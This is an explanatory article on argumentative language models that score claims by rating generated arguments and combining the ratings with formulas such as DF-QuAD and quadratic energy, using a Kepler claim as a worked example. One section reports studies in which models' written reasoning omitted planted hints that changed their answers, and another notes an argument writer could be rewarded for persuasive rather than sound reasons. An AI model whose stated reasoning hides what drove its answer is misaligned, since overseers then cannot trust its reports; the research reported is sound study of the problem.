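# Argumentative LLMs: scoring a claim from model-generated arguments, and what the score shows

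## Weighing arguments by number, and what one can ask of the result

An argumentative large language model (ArgLLM) scores a claim by combining a language model with a fixed formula. The language model writes arguments for and against the claim and rates each from 0 to 1, and the formula turns the ratings into a single score. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* and illustrated it with a claim about the astronomer Johannes Kepler, "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain." The language model, Mixtral, wrote one argument for the claim, that Kepler's works were once controversial, and rated it 0.85. It wrote one against, which starts from the lack of precise historical records, and rated it 0.70. The formula returned 0.75, and because their experiments count any score above 0.5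 as true, the verdict was "True". Prompting for a direct answer and for a step-by-step answer both gave "False".

The final score of 0.75 depends on the claim's starting score as well as the two ratings. Under the formula that Freedman and colleagues use in their main experiments, the claim must start at about 0.71 to reach 0.75, so most of the confidence in this example comes from the starting score. From a neutral start of 0.5, the same two arguments would raise the claim only to 0.575.

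After the ratings, the rest of the method is arithmetic that anyone can repeat, which is much of its appeal. It is harder to determine whether the score reflects real reasoning, and that depends first on what the ratings are.

### What a language model does when it gives a number

A language model produces text one small piece (a "token") at a time, choosing each from probabilities it computes from the text so far. It produces a confidence figure the same way, without a separate measurement of confidence. When it writes "0.85", something inside the model has to make that number more likely than "0.40".

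The most obvious possibility is that the number reflects fluency, and is high when the words of the model's answer were highly probable. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B but also on Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small. They showed the model a question with its own earlier answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. A related paper, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), prints a prompt of this kind, which offers ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain" and allows no reasoning.

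Fluency, captured by six measures of how probable the answer's words were, accounted for only 10% of the variation in stated confidence. The model's internal activity at the line break just after the answer accounted for 38%, and at that point the model had not yet processed the request for a rating. To test whether this activity carried confidence, Kumaran and colleagues copied it from a question on which the model was unsure into one on which it was sure. Stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Copying activity between two confident cases had no comparable effect. The researchers also blocked the model from attending to the question and answer when it gave its rating, and this changed the output no more than a control did. The model seems to assess its answer while producing it and retrieve the assessment later.

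This finding suggests that such numbers are not arbitrary, but it applies to ArgLLMs only by analogy. The experiments concern a model's confidence in its own answers, mostly short factual ones, whereas in an ArgLLM the model rates the strength of an argument that another model may have written.

Even a number with a real internal source can be a poor one. Gemma's stated confidence was moderately informative. Given one right and one wrong answer, it was higher for the right one about 71% of the time. Smaller models can do much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, under a simple prompt, instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. It also cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found that the internal signal for calibration and the signal for stated confidence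 point in unrelated directions. A model can therefore contain information about its own errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

### Why written reasoning need not show what produced an answer

Since about 2022, a common technique has been "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. These steps look like an explanation and might reveal more than an opaque number does. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the system reached its output. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people will trust it.

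Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a cue. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by adding biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or a suggestion from a supposed authority. The models' answers shifted towards the cue, but their written reasoning didn't mention it. Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on two models that did, planting six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. Among the cases where the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful ones.

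Young then tested the same six hints on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency least often, at 35.5%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in roughly 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. The low figures of 2025 are therefore not inevitable, but a reader who sees only the final answer would still miss most acknowledgements.

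These percentages depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. Researchers also dispute what the test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, from experiments on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, that a chain can be faithful without naming the hint. For instance, a remark that "a Stanford professor" favours option C might lead the model to a reason for choosing C, which it then sets out in full and relies on without mentioning the remark.

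Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young also describes, cut chains of thought short and inserted mistakes in them to see whether Claude models changed their answers. The effect varied a good deal from task to task. A model's answer depends on its written steps only some of the time.

One way around the problem is to have something other than the language model carry out the last step. Lyu and colleagues had a model translate a question into a program and then ran the program, so that the steps shown were the steps that produced the answer. This works when a question can be written as code. Freedman and colleagues give the example of whether milk is a sensible drink for someone with a cough. No obvious program would answer that, but there are reasons on either side. ArgLLMs apply a formula to those reasons, drawn from three decades of work on formal argumentation.

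### From attack graphs to numerical strengths

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) represents arguments as a graph, in which each node is an argument and each arrow is an attack, and ignores their content. In Dung's example, two people from countries at war dispute who is blocking negotiations. The first speaker complains that the other's government does not recognise theirs, and the second replies with the same complaint. These two arguments attack each other, so a cautious reasoner would accept neither. The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist one, which attacks the reply and goes unanswered. The first speaker's two arguments are now acceptable together, because they do not attack each other and between them they attack every argument that attacks either one.

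Dung's graph cannot represent one argument supporting another. *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2005) added a second kind of arrow for support; "bipolar" refers to the two kinds. Support proved harder to define than attack, and the conclusions one can draw from a support arrow depend on the definition. A later comparison, *Bipolarity in argumentation graphs* (Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2013), gives the example of a degree with honours that supports getting a scholarship. This could mean that the degree guarantees the scholarship, or only that the scholarship requires it. If the degree is required, losing the honours rules the scholarship out. But if students on modest incomes also qualify, losing the honours does not rule it out.

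Both of these frameworks sort arguments into accepted and not accepted. Numbers allow finer grades. In 2016, Rago, Toni and colleagues proposed DF-QuAD, the rule that most ArgLLMs now use, in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*. It fixed a fault in an earlier algorithm, QuAD, which could give an opinion with very strong attackers and no supporters a strength of 0, then a fairly high strength once one weak supporter was added. Under DF-QuAD, a weak supporter has only a small effect. The paper's worked example is about how to control a building's ventilation, and every option and argument starts at 0.5. Central control has two supporting arguments, one of which is attacked by three others, and ends at about 0.77. User control has one supporter and one attacker, which are evenly matched, so it stays at 0.5. These figures come from QuAD, but DF-QuAD gives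 the same ones here, because both rules leave user control at 0.5 and they agree wherever an argument has only supporters or only attackers.

Baroni, Rago and Toni put this family of methods into a common form in *How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?* (2018) and *From fine-grained properties to broad principles for gradual argumentation* (2019), and ArgLLMs use their vocabulary. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) is a graph of arguments linked by support and attack. Each argument has a base score, which is its strength before its supporters and attackers are taken into account. A gradual semantics is the rule that takes them into account to calculate each argument's final strength. In the Kepler example, the graph has three nodes, the claim and two arguments. Nothing supports or attacks the two arguments, so their final strengths equal their base scores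 of 0.85 and 0.70. The claim moves from its base score to a final strength of 0.75.

In their 2018 paper, Baroni and colleagues also gather from the literature 29 properties that a sensible rule should have, and derive them from two broad principles, balance and monotonicity. Roughly, a claim whose two sides are evenly matched should keep its base score, and strengthening a supporter should never lower the claim's score. These requirements apply to the rule and not to the source of the base scores, so a rule that meets them all will process bad ratings the same way as good ones.

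People have filled that gap in various ways. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, start every proposal before the European Parliament at 0.5 and every argument from a speech at 0.2, without judging quality. Freedman and colleagues ask a language model for the ratings. They concede that the strength of an argument is quite subjective and that human raters would probably disagree widely, so they assess the ratings indirectly, by whether the resulting verdicts on claims are correct. This is a reasonable test of whether the system works but a weaker test of what the ratings mean, because a correct verdict can come from a good starting score and mediocre ratings.

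In *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability*, Prakken distinguishes three ways an argument can be strong: its premises support its conclusion, it holds up well in a critical discussion, or it persuades people. An argument can be strong in one way and weak in another. For example, a longer argument gives an opponent more steps to challenge, yet it may persuade an audience that already accepts each step. Prakken also notes that the nodes in these graphs are often plain statements, which can be true or false, whereas Dung had whole inferences in mind. This difference matters in the Kepler example, where 0.85 could mean that Kepler's works were very probably controversial, or that controversy is a very good reason to believe in a Spanish ban. The first could easily be 0.95 and the second 0.3.

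### Four questions in place of one

The question "Does the score reflect real reasoning?" can now be split into narrower ones. An explanation of the score is *faithful to the calculation* if it shows exactly how the output followed from the rated arguments. ArgLLM explanations have this property by design. Freedman and colleagues call their method faithfully explainable, borrowing a phrase from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin about interpretable models, whose explanations are "faithful to what the model actually computes". The explanation shows everything the formula computes, but not how the language model wrote the arguments and chose the numbers.

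An explanation is *faithful to the model* if it reflects what caused the language model to write, rate or choose as it did. This is the sense at stake in the experiments with planted hints, and nothing in the formula secures it. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, two of the researchers behind ArgLLMs, found that the reasons models state match the apparent drivers of their choices only in part. (Cunningham and colleagues use "faithful" in yet another way, for a summary that is true to its source.)

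The other two questions are about the score itself. *Stability* is how little the score changes when someone repeats or rewords the question or slightly alters the settings. *Calibration* is how closely scores match the share of claims that are true. If scores are well calibrated, about 70% of the claims that score 0.7 are true.

A made-up variant of the Kepler case shows how a score can pass one of these tests and fail another. In it, the claim starts at a neutral 0.5 and the argument against it is rated 0.70. The model first rates the supporting argument 0.60, so the formula gives 0.45 and the claim is judged false. Then someone adds to the prompt that a well-known historian believes the claim. The model now rates the same argument 0.85, which raises the score to 0.575, and the claim is judged true. The graph shows how the formula produced 0.575, and anyone can redo the calculation, but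 it doesn't show that mentioning the historian changed the verdict. The score may also be stable, with twenty runs of the second prompt all returning 0.575. It might even be calibrated, if historians' opinions are a good enough guide across many such claims.

A system can also be well calibrated without being stable. Suppose it scores 200 claims, half of them true. On Monday it gives 100 of them a score of 0.7, and 70 of those are true. It gives the rest 0.3, and 30 of those are true. On Tuesday the totals are the same, but some claims have switched groups. The system is perfectly calibrated on both days, yet its score for a particular claim may have changed from 0.7 to 0.3.

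## How a model is asked for arguments and ratings

The 0.85 and 0.70 in the Kepler example are a language model's replies to a short prompt, and their meaning depends a good deal on how that prompt is worded. An ArgLLM sends the model two main kinds of request, one for an argument and one for a number that rates it. Freedman and colleagues print both prompts in full, along with several they tried and rejected.

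### The request for arguments

At depth 1, the model gets two separate requests, one for an argument supporting the claim and one for an argument attacking it, which makes a tree of three nodes including the claim. At depth 2, the model gets the same pair of requests about each of those two arguments, which adds four nodes for a total of seven. Other systems use different shapes. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026), for instance, puts a decision option at the root and allows any number of supporters and attackers.

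Freedman and colleagues prompt the model for a single short argument that bears on whether the claim is true. They tell it to give one only if it finds a "valid and convincing" case, and otherwise to return "N/A". The prompt ends with an instruction to take a deep breath, which comes from Optimization by PROmpting, a method in which a language model searches for prompt wordings that score well. They cap each argument at 128 tokens, somewhat under 100 words. They also leave some randomness in the choice of words, so the same prompt can produce different arguments.

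The prompt has a slot for only one statement, so at the second layer it contains a first-layer argument but not the original claim. When the model has to attack "Kepler's works were once controversial", for example, the prompt doesn't mention Spain. Nothing in it would lead the model to make the obvious objection that many controversial books were never banned. The second layer therefore mostly tests whether the first-layer arguments are true, not whether they matter to the claim.

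The "N/A" option exists because some claims have no sensible argument on one side. Without it, the model would have to invent a supporting argument for the claim that the Earth is flat. One of the rejected prompts allowed "N/A" only if the model was truly unable to produce an argument, and cast the model as a professional debater who argues even against personal beliefs. The same model could easily build a balanced tree under the debater prompt and a lopsided one under the prompt that Freedman and colleagues chose.

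The chosen prompt also contained a mistake, which Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) corrected in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*. In brackets, it defined an argument as worth giving when "there is a non-zero probability that the claim is true". This condition makes sense in a request for support, but it also appeared in requests for an attack. A strong attack on a plainly false claim should be easy to write, yet a model that followed the instruction literally would return "N/A" because the condition is not met.

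A missing attacking argument can reverse the verdict. Suppose a false claim starts at a neutral 0.5, its supporting argument is rated a weak 0.3, and the attacking argument would be rated 0.9. With both arguments, the formula from the Kepler example gives 0.2, so the claim is judged false. Without the attacking argument, the formula gives 0.65 and the claim is judged true.

In the corrected version, the request for an attack refers to a non-zero probability that the claim is *false*. The 2024 results come from the old wording, but the error probably had little effect on them. Both papers report results for GPT-4o mini on the same three sets of 500 claims, at two depths and with two kinds of starting score. In all twelve settings, the model's accuracy under the old and new prompts differed by no more than about 0.02.

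### The request for ratings

The second prompt shows the model one argument and its parent, the statement that the argument supports or attacks. It tells the model to act as an analyst and asks how confident it is, from 0% to 100%, that the argument makes a compelling case for or against the parent. That percentage, converted to a number from 0 to 1, becomes the argument's base score. In the original ArgLLMs, the same model writes the arguments and rates them.

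The model generates each argument in a separate request. The prompt for rating an argument includes neither the opposing argument nor any replies from the layer below. A full depth-2 tree takes six requests for arguments and six for ratings, plus one more if the model also rates the claim.

The 0.85 in the Kepler example is ambiguous because this prompt combines several things in one number. The model has to consider both the argument's relevance (how well it supports or refutes its parent) and its "correctness, accuracy and truthfulness". The prompt also defines the scale in terms of confidence, from 0% for a definitely invalid argument to 100% for a definitely valid one, with values in between expressing some level of uncertainty.

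Two arguments can get the same rating for different reasons. Suppose a model gives two arguments that Spain banned Kepler's books. The first is that the Spanish Inquisition banned a great many books, which is true but only weakly relevant to Kepler. The second is that a particular Spanish decree named Kepler's books, which would settle the question if it were true, but the model can't confirm it. Both might reasonably get 0.5, and that rating doesn't show that the second argument is worth checking in the archives and the first isn't.

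The prompt also encourages the model to "err on the side of caution" and give moderate probabilities when it isn't sure. This advice suits probabilities, where 0.5 expresses ignorance, but the formula treats the rating as a strength, and only a strength of 0 has no effect. If the model rates a supporter 0.5 because it has no idea, and nothing opposes that supporter, the formula raises a neutral claim from 0.5 to 0.75, which treats ignorance about the argument as fairly good evidence for the claim.

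The rejected rating prompts combined other sets of qualities in one score. One asked for a certainty score based on clarity, coherence and evidence, but didn't show the parent, so the model could not judge relevance to a particular claim. Another asked for a quality score based on factuality, relevance and effectiveness. Freedman and colleagues tried three generation prompts with three rating prompts, using Mistral and Mixtral on 200 claims from each of two datasets. They kept the pair that gave the most accurate verdicts on average, without selecting for a rating that measures a single quality.

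Zhou and colleagues also tested three methods that don't ask the model for a number. These sample ten responses and infer the model's uncertainty from how much the responses agree. The plain rating prompt gave the best accuracy more often than any of the three. The sampling methods also can't supply a starting score for the claim, because the claim comes from a dataset, not the model.

### The starting score of the claim

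The rating prompt doesn't work for the claim, since the claim has no parent. Freedman and colleagues sometimes set the claim's starting rating to a neutral 0.5, so the arguments alone determine which side of 0.5 the final score falls on. Alternatively, they use a third prompt to ask the model how confident it is, again from 0% to 100%, that the statement is "correct, accurate and truthful".

This third prompt is almost word for word the same as the prompt for a rival method, in which the model states its confidence in the claim without any arguments. When the starting score is estimated, the calculation therefore begins with the model's direct answer, and the arguments adjust it. Two trees can look identical but differ greatly in how much the arguments affect the final score, so readers need to know where the starting score came from.

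Medical claims need more context because they concern a particular patient. For these, Freedman and colleagues put the background information into the claim, followed by the statement to be judged in light of it. The model therefore has the patient's details when it estimates a starting score.

### The Kepler claim as a rated tree

The tree below extends the Kepler example to depth 2. The claim and the two first-layer arguments follow Freedman and colleagues' example, though the attacking argument is paraphrased. The four second-layer arguments and their ratings are made up for illustration.

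| Position in the tree | Statement | Base score |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. | 0.5 if neutral; about 0.71 if estimated |
| Supporter of the claim | Kepler's works were once controversial. | 0.85 |
| Supporter of that supporter | The Lutheran church in Linz barred Kepler from communion. | 0.6 |
| Attacker of that supporter | Catholic and Protestant astronomers alike used Kepler's planetary tables. | 0.8 |
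| Attacker of the claim | Without precise historical records, nobody can confirm a ban. | 0.70 |
| Supporter of that attacker | Many records of Spanish censorship are lost. | 0.7 |
| Attacker of that attacker | The Inquisition printed its lists of banned books, and copies survive. | 0.5 |

The second layer doesn't change the arguments' base scores of 0.85 and 0.70, because the evaluator never receives it. It affects those arguments only later, when the formula calculates their final strengths.

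An argument favours the claim if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, including zero, and opposes the claim if the number is odd. The argument about printed lists of banned books favours the claim because it attacks an attacker, while the argument about planetary tables opposes the claim because it attacks a supporter. Three arguments in this tree favour the claim and three oppose it.

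### A separate evaluator, and words in place of numbers

Several later systems keep the tree but change the source of the arguments or the ratings. In *MArgE*, Ng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) have three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini) write the arguments and a stronger one, GPT-4o mini, provide the ratings. The researchers hope an outside evaluator will be less prone to the biases of the models that wrote the arguments.

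Each of the three models writes up to three one-sentence arguments per node and chooses which side to argue, starting each argument with "Agree" or "Disagree". The system then pools the arguments and can merge very similar ones. Letting the model choose sides is more flexible than always asking for one supporter and one attacker, but the model's own verdict can then influence which arguments it writes, before the arguments are scored. The prompts for Llama and Phi tell the model to judge whether the claim is likely to be true and then write mostly arguments for that side, while Mistral's prompt tells it to consider both perspectives. If a tree has three supporters and no attackers, the question may really be one-sided, or the model may just have followed its first guess.

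GPT-4o mini picks one of seven labels for each argument instead of giving a percentage, and a fixed table turns the label into a number. "Certain" becomes 0.95, "almost certain" becomes 0.80, and the rest fall in steps of 0.15 to "uncertain" at 0.05. In the Kepler tree, the supporter's 0.85 would have to become 0.80 or 0.95. That seems a small loss, since a model probably can't tell an argument rated 0.85 from one rated 0.83.

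If the evaluator also rates the claim, it chooses from five labels, and "uncertain" becomes 0.50, which leaves the claim neutral. An argument with the same label has almost no effect. This fits the formula better than the cautious percentages do, because the evaluator can't vouch for such an argument. In one of Ng and colleagues' examples, about Americans going to college, two arguments got 0.05 and barely counted. The labels still combine several judgements, because the evaluator is prompted to consider how directly the argument addresses the claim, whether it has a factual basis and whether it is ambiguous, and then to express how persuasive it is as a degree of certainty.

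A separate evaluator increases the amount of text to process. With two writers and a depth-2 tree, GPT-4o mini processed roughly 12,000 to 13,000 input tokens per claim, mainly because each argument went into its own prompt with the instructions repeated. Ng and colleagues estimate that rating several arguments in one prompt would cut this by about 70%, perhaps with a slight loss of accuracy.

### Arguments from documents and debates

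A model that writes its own arguments can invent facts. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by retrieving passages relevant to the claim from documents and treating each passage as an argument. It then labels how the passages bear on the claim and on each other. It skips the rating step and gives every passage a base score of 0.5.

Uniform scores avoid ratings whose basis is unclear, but they discard information. A passage from a historian of the Inquisition would start with the same score as an anonymous forum post, and only the pattern of support and attack could make their final scores differ. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) added model-estimated scores to ArgRAG, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a model called Jev that returns scores for fixed answer options. Accuracy rose in all six of their settings, by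 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points. The interactive system *ArgLLM-App* (2026) can build a tree from a PDF, but it still asks the language model directly for the base scores.

Han and colleagues also propose Qnt-Arg, a method for debates. It starts from a transcript and runs the same language model once for each speaker, giving it that speaker's statements in order. In each run, the model produces one argument and labels it as supporting or attacking the claim. At depth 2, each run adds one supporting and one attacking argument and selects the first-layer arguments they target. A debate with four speakers gives five nodes at depth 1 and 13 at depth 2. As in real debates, some arguments may receive several replies and others none.

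Qnt-Arg uses separate ratings for an argument's validity and the validity of its link to the parent, rather than combining these judgements in one number. The first rating becomes the base score and the second becomes a weight on the arrow. An argument's contribution is its strength multiplied by that weight. If the supporter in the Kepler example got 0.95 for validity and 0.3 for its link to the ban, it would contribute 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.29, compared with 0.85 under the single rating. A reader could also see that the weak point is the link, not the fact.

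In one of Han and colleagues' cases, the weights changed the verdict. The debate was on whether to accept performance-enhancing drugs in sport, and the claim was, correctly, that the side in favour would gain more audience support. A model that scores fixed answer options gave this claim a starting score of 0.385. Two of the second-layer arguments questioned whether the other side's emotional anecdotes would win over undecided voters. With the actual weights on those two arguments, the claim ended at 0.53 and the verdict was right, but setting those weights to zero lowered the final score to 0.49 and made the verdict wrong. Across six debate datasets, replacing the two ratings with a single one lowered accuracy modestly, from 78.4% to 76.7%. The stronger case for separate ratings is probably that people can understand them.

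### Ratings learned from verdicts or taken from a user

All the ratings so far come from a model with no special training in giving them. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, train a separate rating model. It first learns to reproduce the ratings a language model gives when asked directly. The researchers then run its ratings through the formula, compare the claim's final score with the correct answer (1 for true, 0 for false, 0.5 for uncertain), and adjust the model to reduce the error. They can also penalise it for giving different ratings to paraphrases of the same argument. The claim always starts at 0.5, so the rating model can't rely on a good starting score to get the right answer.

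Training makes the ratings more useful, but it also changes what they represent. A trained rating is whatever number helps the formula reach the right verdict, given the other arguments that usually appear with it. It may track truth or relevance, but the main training signal doesn't require it to. The researchers also train the model that writes the arguments, rewarding it according to the claim's final score. The model can therefore be rewarded for an argument that moves the score toward the correct verdict, whether or not a person would find it a good reason.

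Ratings can also come from the person the decision is for. Civit, Rago and colleagues (2026) develop this approach in *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation*, without using a language model. In their example, a robot must choose whether to feed a patient slowly or quickly. The example has six arguments, including that eating slowly causes boredom and that eating quickly carries a small risk of difficulty swallowing. Few patients could say whether the boredom argument should be rated 0.3 or 0.4, but most could say which arguments matter more to them, and whether one matters *much* more.

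The method turns such an ordering into distances. The most important arguments get a distance of 1. Each step down the order adds 1 if the user merely prefers the higher argument and, in this example, 3 if the user much prefers it. The base score of an argument at distance d is then

low + (high − low) × (D − d) / (D − 1)

where D is the distance of the least important arguments, and "high" and "low" are limits that the designer sets. Suppose that the user much prefers the two arguments about safety to the two about relaxation, and prefers those in turn to the two about enjoyment. The distances are 1, 4 and 5. With limits of 0.8 and 0.2, the safety arguments get 0.8, the relaxation arguments get 0.2 + 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.35, and the enjoyment arguments get 0.2.

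These scores change what the robot does. When every argument starts at 0.5, the fast pace scores slightly higher than the slow one, 0.505 to 0.5, under the quadratic energy rule, an alternative to DF-QuAD. With the user's ordering, the slow pace scores higher, 0.54 to 0.40. A base score here measures how important an argument is to one person, so a low score doesn't mean the argument is false. For example, eating slowly may well be boring, but this user cares more about choking.

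The ordering doesn't fully determine the scores, because the limits and the size of a "much preferred" step still have to be chosen. Civit and colleagues point out that limits of 0.9 and 0.85 would keep the same ordering but give all six arguments nearly equal scores.

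## How the ratings are combined into one score

Once every argument has a base score, from either a language model or a patient's preferences, the gradual semantics calculates the claim's final score. It starts with the arguments at the bottom of the tree, which nothing supports or attacks, and works up to the claim. DF-QuAD and its main alternative, quadratic energy, often give the same verdict, but they can give opposite verdicts on the same tree.

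### DF-QuAD step by step

DF-QuAD puts each argument through two steps. The first combines its supporters into one number and its attackers into another. If the strengths on one side are v₁, v₂ and so on up to vₙ, their combined strength is

1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)

Two supporting arguments with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, combine to 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Each extra argument covers part of the remaining distance to 1, so the total never exceeds 1. A side with one argument gets that argument's strength, and a side with none gets 0.

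The second step compares the two sides. With b for the argument's base score, S for its combined supporters and A for its combined attackers, the final strength is

b + (1 − b) × (S − A) if the supporters are ahead

b − b × (A − S) if the attackers are ahead

and simply b if the sides are level. If the supporters lead by 0.2, the argument moves a fifth of the way from its base score to 1. If the attackers lead by 0.2, it moves a fifth of the way to 0.

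Rago, Čyras and Toni show in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation* that both lines reduce to 0.5 + 0.5 × (S − A) when a claim starts at a neutral 0.5. At depth 1, the Kepler claim has one supporter rated 0.85 and one attacker rated 0.70, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575 and counts as true.

At depth 2, the four second-layer arguments from the previous section first change the strengths of the two arguments above them:

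| Statement | Base score | Supporters | Attackers | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler's works were once controversial | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.68 |
| Without precise records, nobody can confirm a ban | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.76 |
| Kepler's works were once banned in Spain | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.46 |

The supporter falls below the attacker, and the claim now counts as false. If the model had rated the argument about Kepler's planetary tables 0.7 instead of 0.8, the supporter's strength would have been 0.765 and the claim would have scored 0.5025, which counts as true. So a change of 0.1 in one rating can reverse the verdict, even though that argument is not about Spain.

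### How big a lead overturns the starting score

These results assume a neutral starting score. Freedman and colleagues' published score of 0.75 implies a starting score of about 0.706, which solves b + (1 − b) × 0.15 = 0.75. From that starting score, the depth-2 tree above would score 0.706 − 0.706 × 0.08, or about 0.65. With the same seven statements and six ratings, the method would therefore classify the claim as true from an estimated starting score and false from a neutral one.

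It is easy to work out how strong the opposition has to be to reverse a starting score. Since only scores above 0.5 count as true, a claim that starts above 0.5 becomes false when b − b × (A − S) is 0.5 or less, which means that

A − S ≥ 1 − 1/(2b)

If a claim starts at 0.8, its attackers must lead by at least 0.375 to reverse the verdict. With one argument on each side, an attacker would need a rating of at least 0.875 to overcome a supporter rated 0.5. If the supporter is rated above 0.625, no single attacker can reverse the verdict, because it would need a rating above 1. Likewise, a claim that starts at 0.2 is judged true only if its supporters lead by more than 0.375.

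The required lead never exceeds 0.5, even for a claim that starts at 1. A model could be completely certain of a claim and still end up with "false" because of one unopposed attacker rated 0.5, which is the kind of rating the prompt encourages when the model isn't sure. An estimated start is thus hard to overturn when both sides have decent arguments and easy to overturn when one side is empty. How often the model returns "N/A" can matter as much as how it rates the arguments it does give. (How often arguments reverse the starting score in practice is the subject of a later section.)

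### Quadratic energy

Nico Potyka proposed the quadratic energy rule in 2018. It adds up the strengths of the supporters and subtracts those of the attackers. The result, E, is called the energy, and the rule converts it into a fraction between 0 and 1:

h = E² / (1 + E²)

If E is positive, the argument's score moves a fraction h of the way from b to 1, which gives b + (1 − b) × h. If E is negative, the score moves the same fraction of the way from b to 0, which gives b − b × h. Han and colleagues write both rules in this form. The rules differ only in how they combine the arguments on each side and how far a given value of E moves the score.

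In the Kepler example at depth 1, E is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15 and h is 0.0225/1.0225, or about 0.022. From a neutral start, the claim ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.022 = 0.511, compared with 0.575 under DF-QuAD, because squaring greatly shrinks the effect of small differences between support and attack. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, work through a similar case about whether a carbon tax reduces emissions. The claim starts at 0.7, with a supporter of 0.8 and an attacker of 0.6. Quadratic energy raises it only to about 0.712, while DF-QuAD would raise it to 0.76.

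A single supporter can raise a neutral claim to at most 0.75 under quadratic energy. Its strength is at most 1, so E is at most 1, h is at most 1/2, and the claim gains at most half of the distance from 0.5 to 1. Under DF-QuAD, the same supporter could raise the claim to 1. A noncommittal rating also has less effect under quadratic energy. An unopposed supporter rated 0.5 raises a neutral claim to 0.6, compared with 0.75 under DF-QuAD.

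Despite these differences, the two rules must give the same label at depth 1 when the claim starts at a neutral 0.5 and each side has at most one argument. Both rules put the claim above 0.5 exactly when the supporter is stronger than the attacker, which in quadratic energy means that E is positive. They move the score by different amounts, but the label depends only on the direction.

That guarantee fails in other settings. If a claim has two supporters of 0.5 and one attacker of 0.9, DF-QuAD combines the supporters to 0.75, so the claim scores 0.425 and is labeled false. Quadratic energy adds the supporters to 1.0, so the claim scores 0.505 and is labeled true. The two rules also give different labels on the depth-2 Kepler tree. Under quadratic energy, the second layer lowers the supporter only from 0.85 to about 0.817 and raises the attacker only from 0.70 to about 0.712. The supporter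 is still stronger than the attacker, so the claim scores 0.506 and is labeled true, whereas DF-QuAD scored it 0.46, which is false.

Estimated starting scores are a third source of disagreement, because quadratic energy needs a much larger lead to overturn them. By the same condition as before, the required lead is √(2b − 1).

| Starting score | Lead attackers need under DF-QuAD | Lead attackers need under quadratic energy |
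|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.447 |
| 0.7 | 0.286 | 0.632 |
| 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.775 |
| 0.9 | 0.444 | 0.894 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

The columns aren't quite on the same scale. DF-QuAD compares the two sides' combined strengths, so its lead can't exceed 1. Quadratic energy compares sums, so five good arguments on one side and one on the other can easily produce a lead of 3. Quadratic energy keeps the score closer to its starting value than DF-QuAD does when each side has one argument, but it can move the score much further when there are many.

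### The two rules on real claims

Freedman and colleagues ran both rules on their three datasets with models from 2024 and earlier, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-4. They describe quadratic energy as slightly worse, but their printed figures don't really support this. Averaged over the 22 combinations of model and dataset, quadratic energy scores 61.6% against 61.3% for DF-QuAD at depth 2 with a neutral start. With an estimated start, both average 65.9% at depth 1, and quadratic energy averages 65.6% against 65.1% at depth 2. At depth 1 with a neutral start, the two rules have identical accuracy in every row. This follows from the arithmetic above, so it doesn't show that the choice of rule is unimportant.

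Ng and colleagues found a larger difference in 2025, with GPT-4o mini as the evaluator. When the claim started from a neutral score, the two rules differed in accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. When GPT-4o mini also rated the claim, DF-QuAD was more accurate by 2.8 to 5.8 points.

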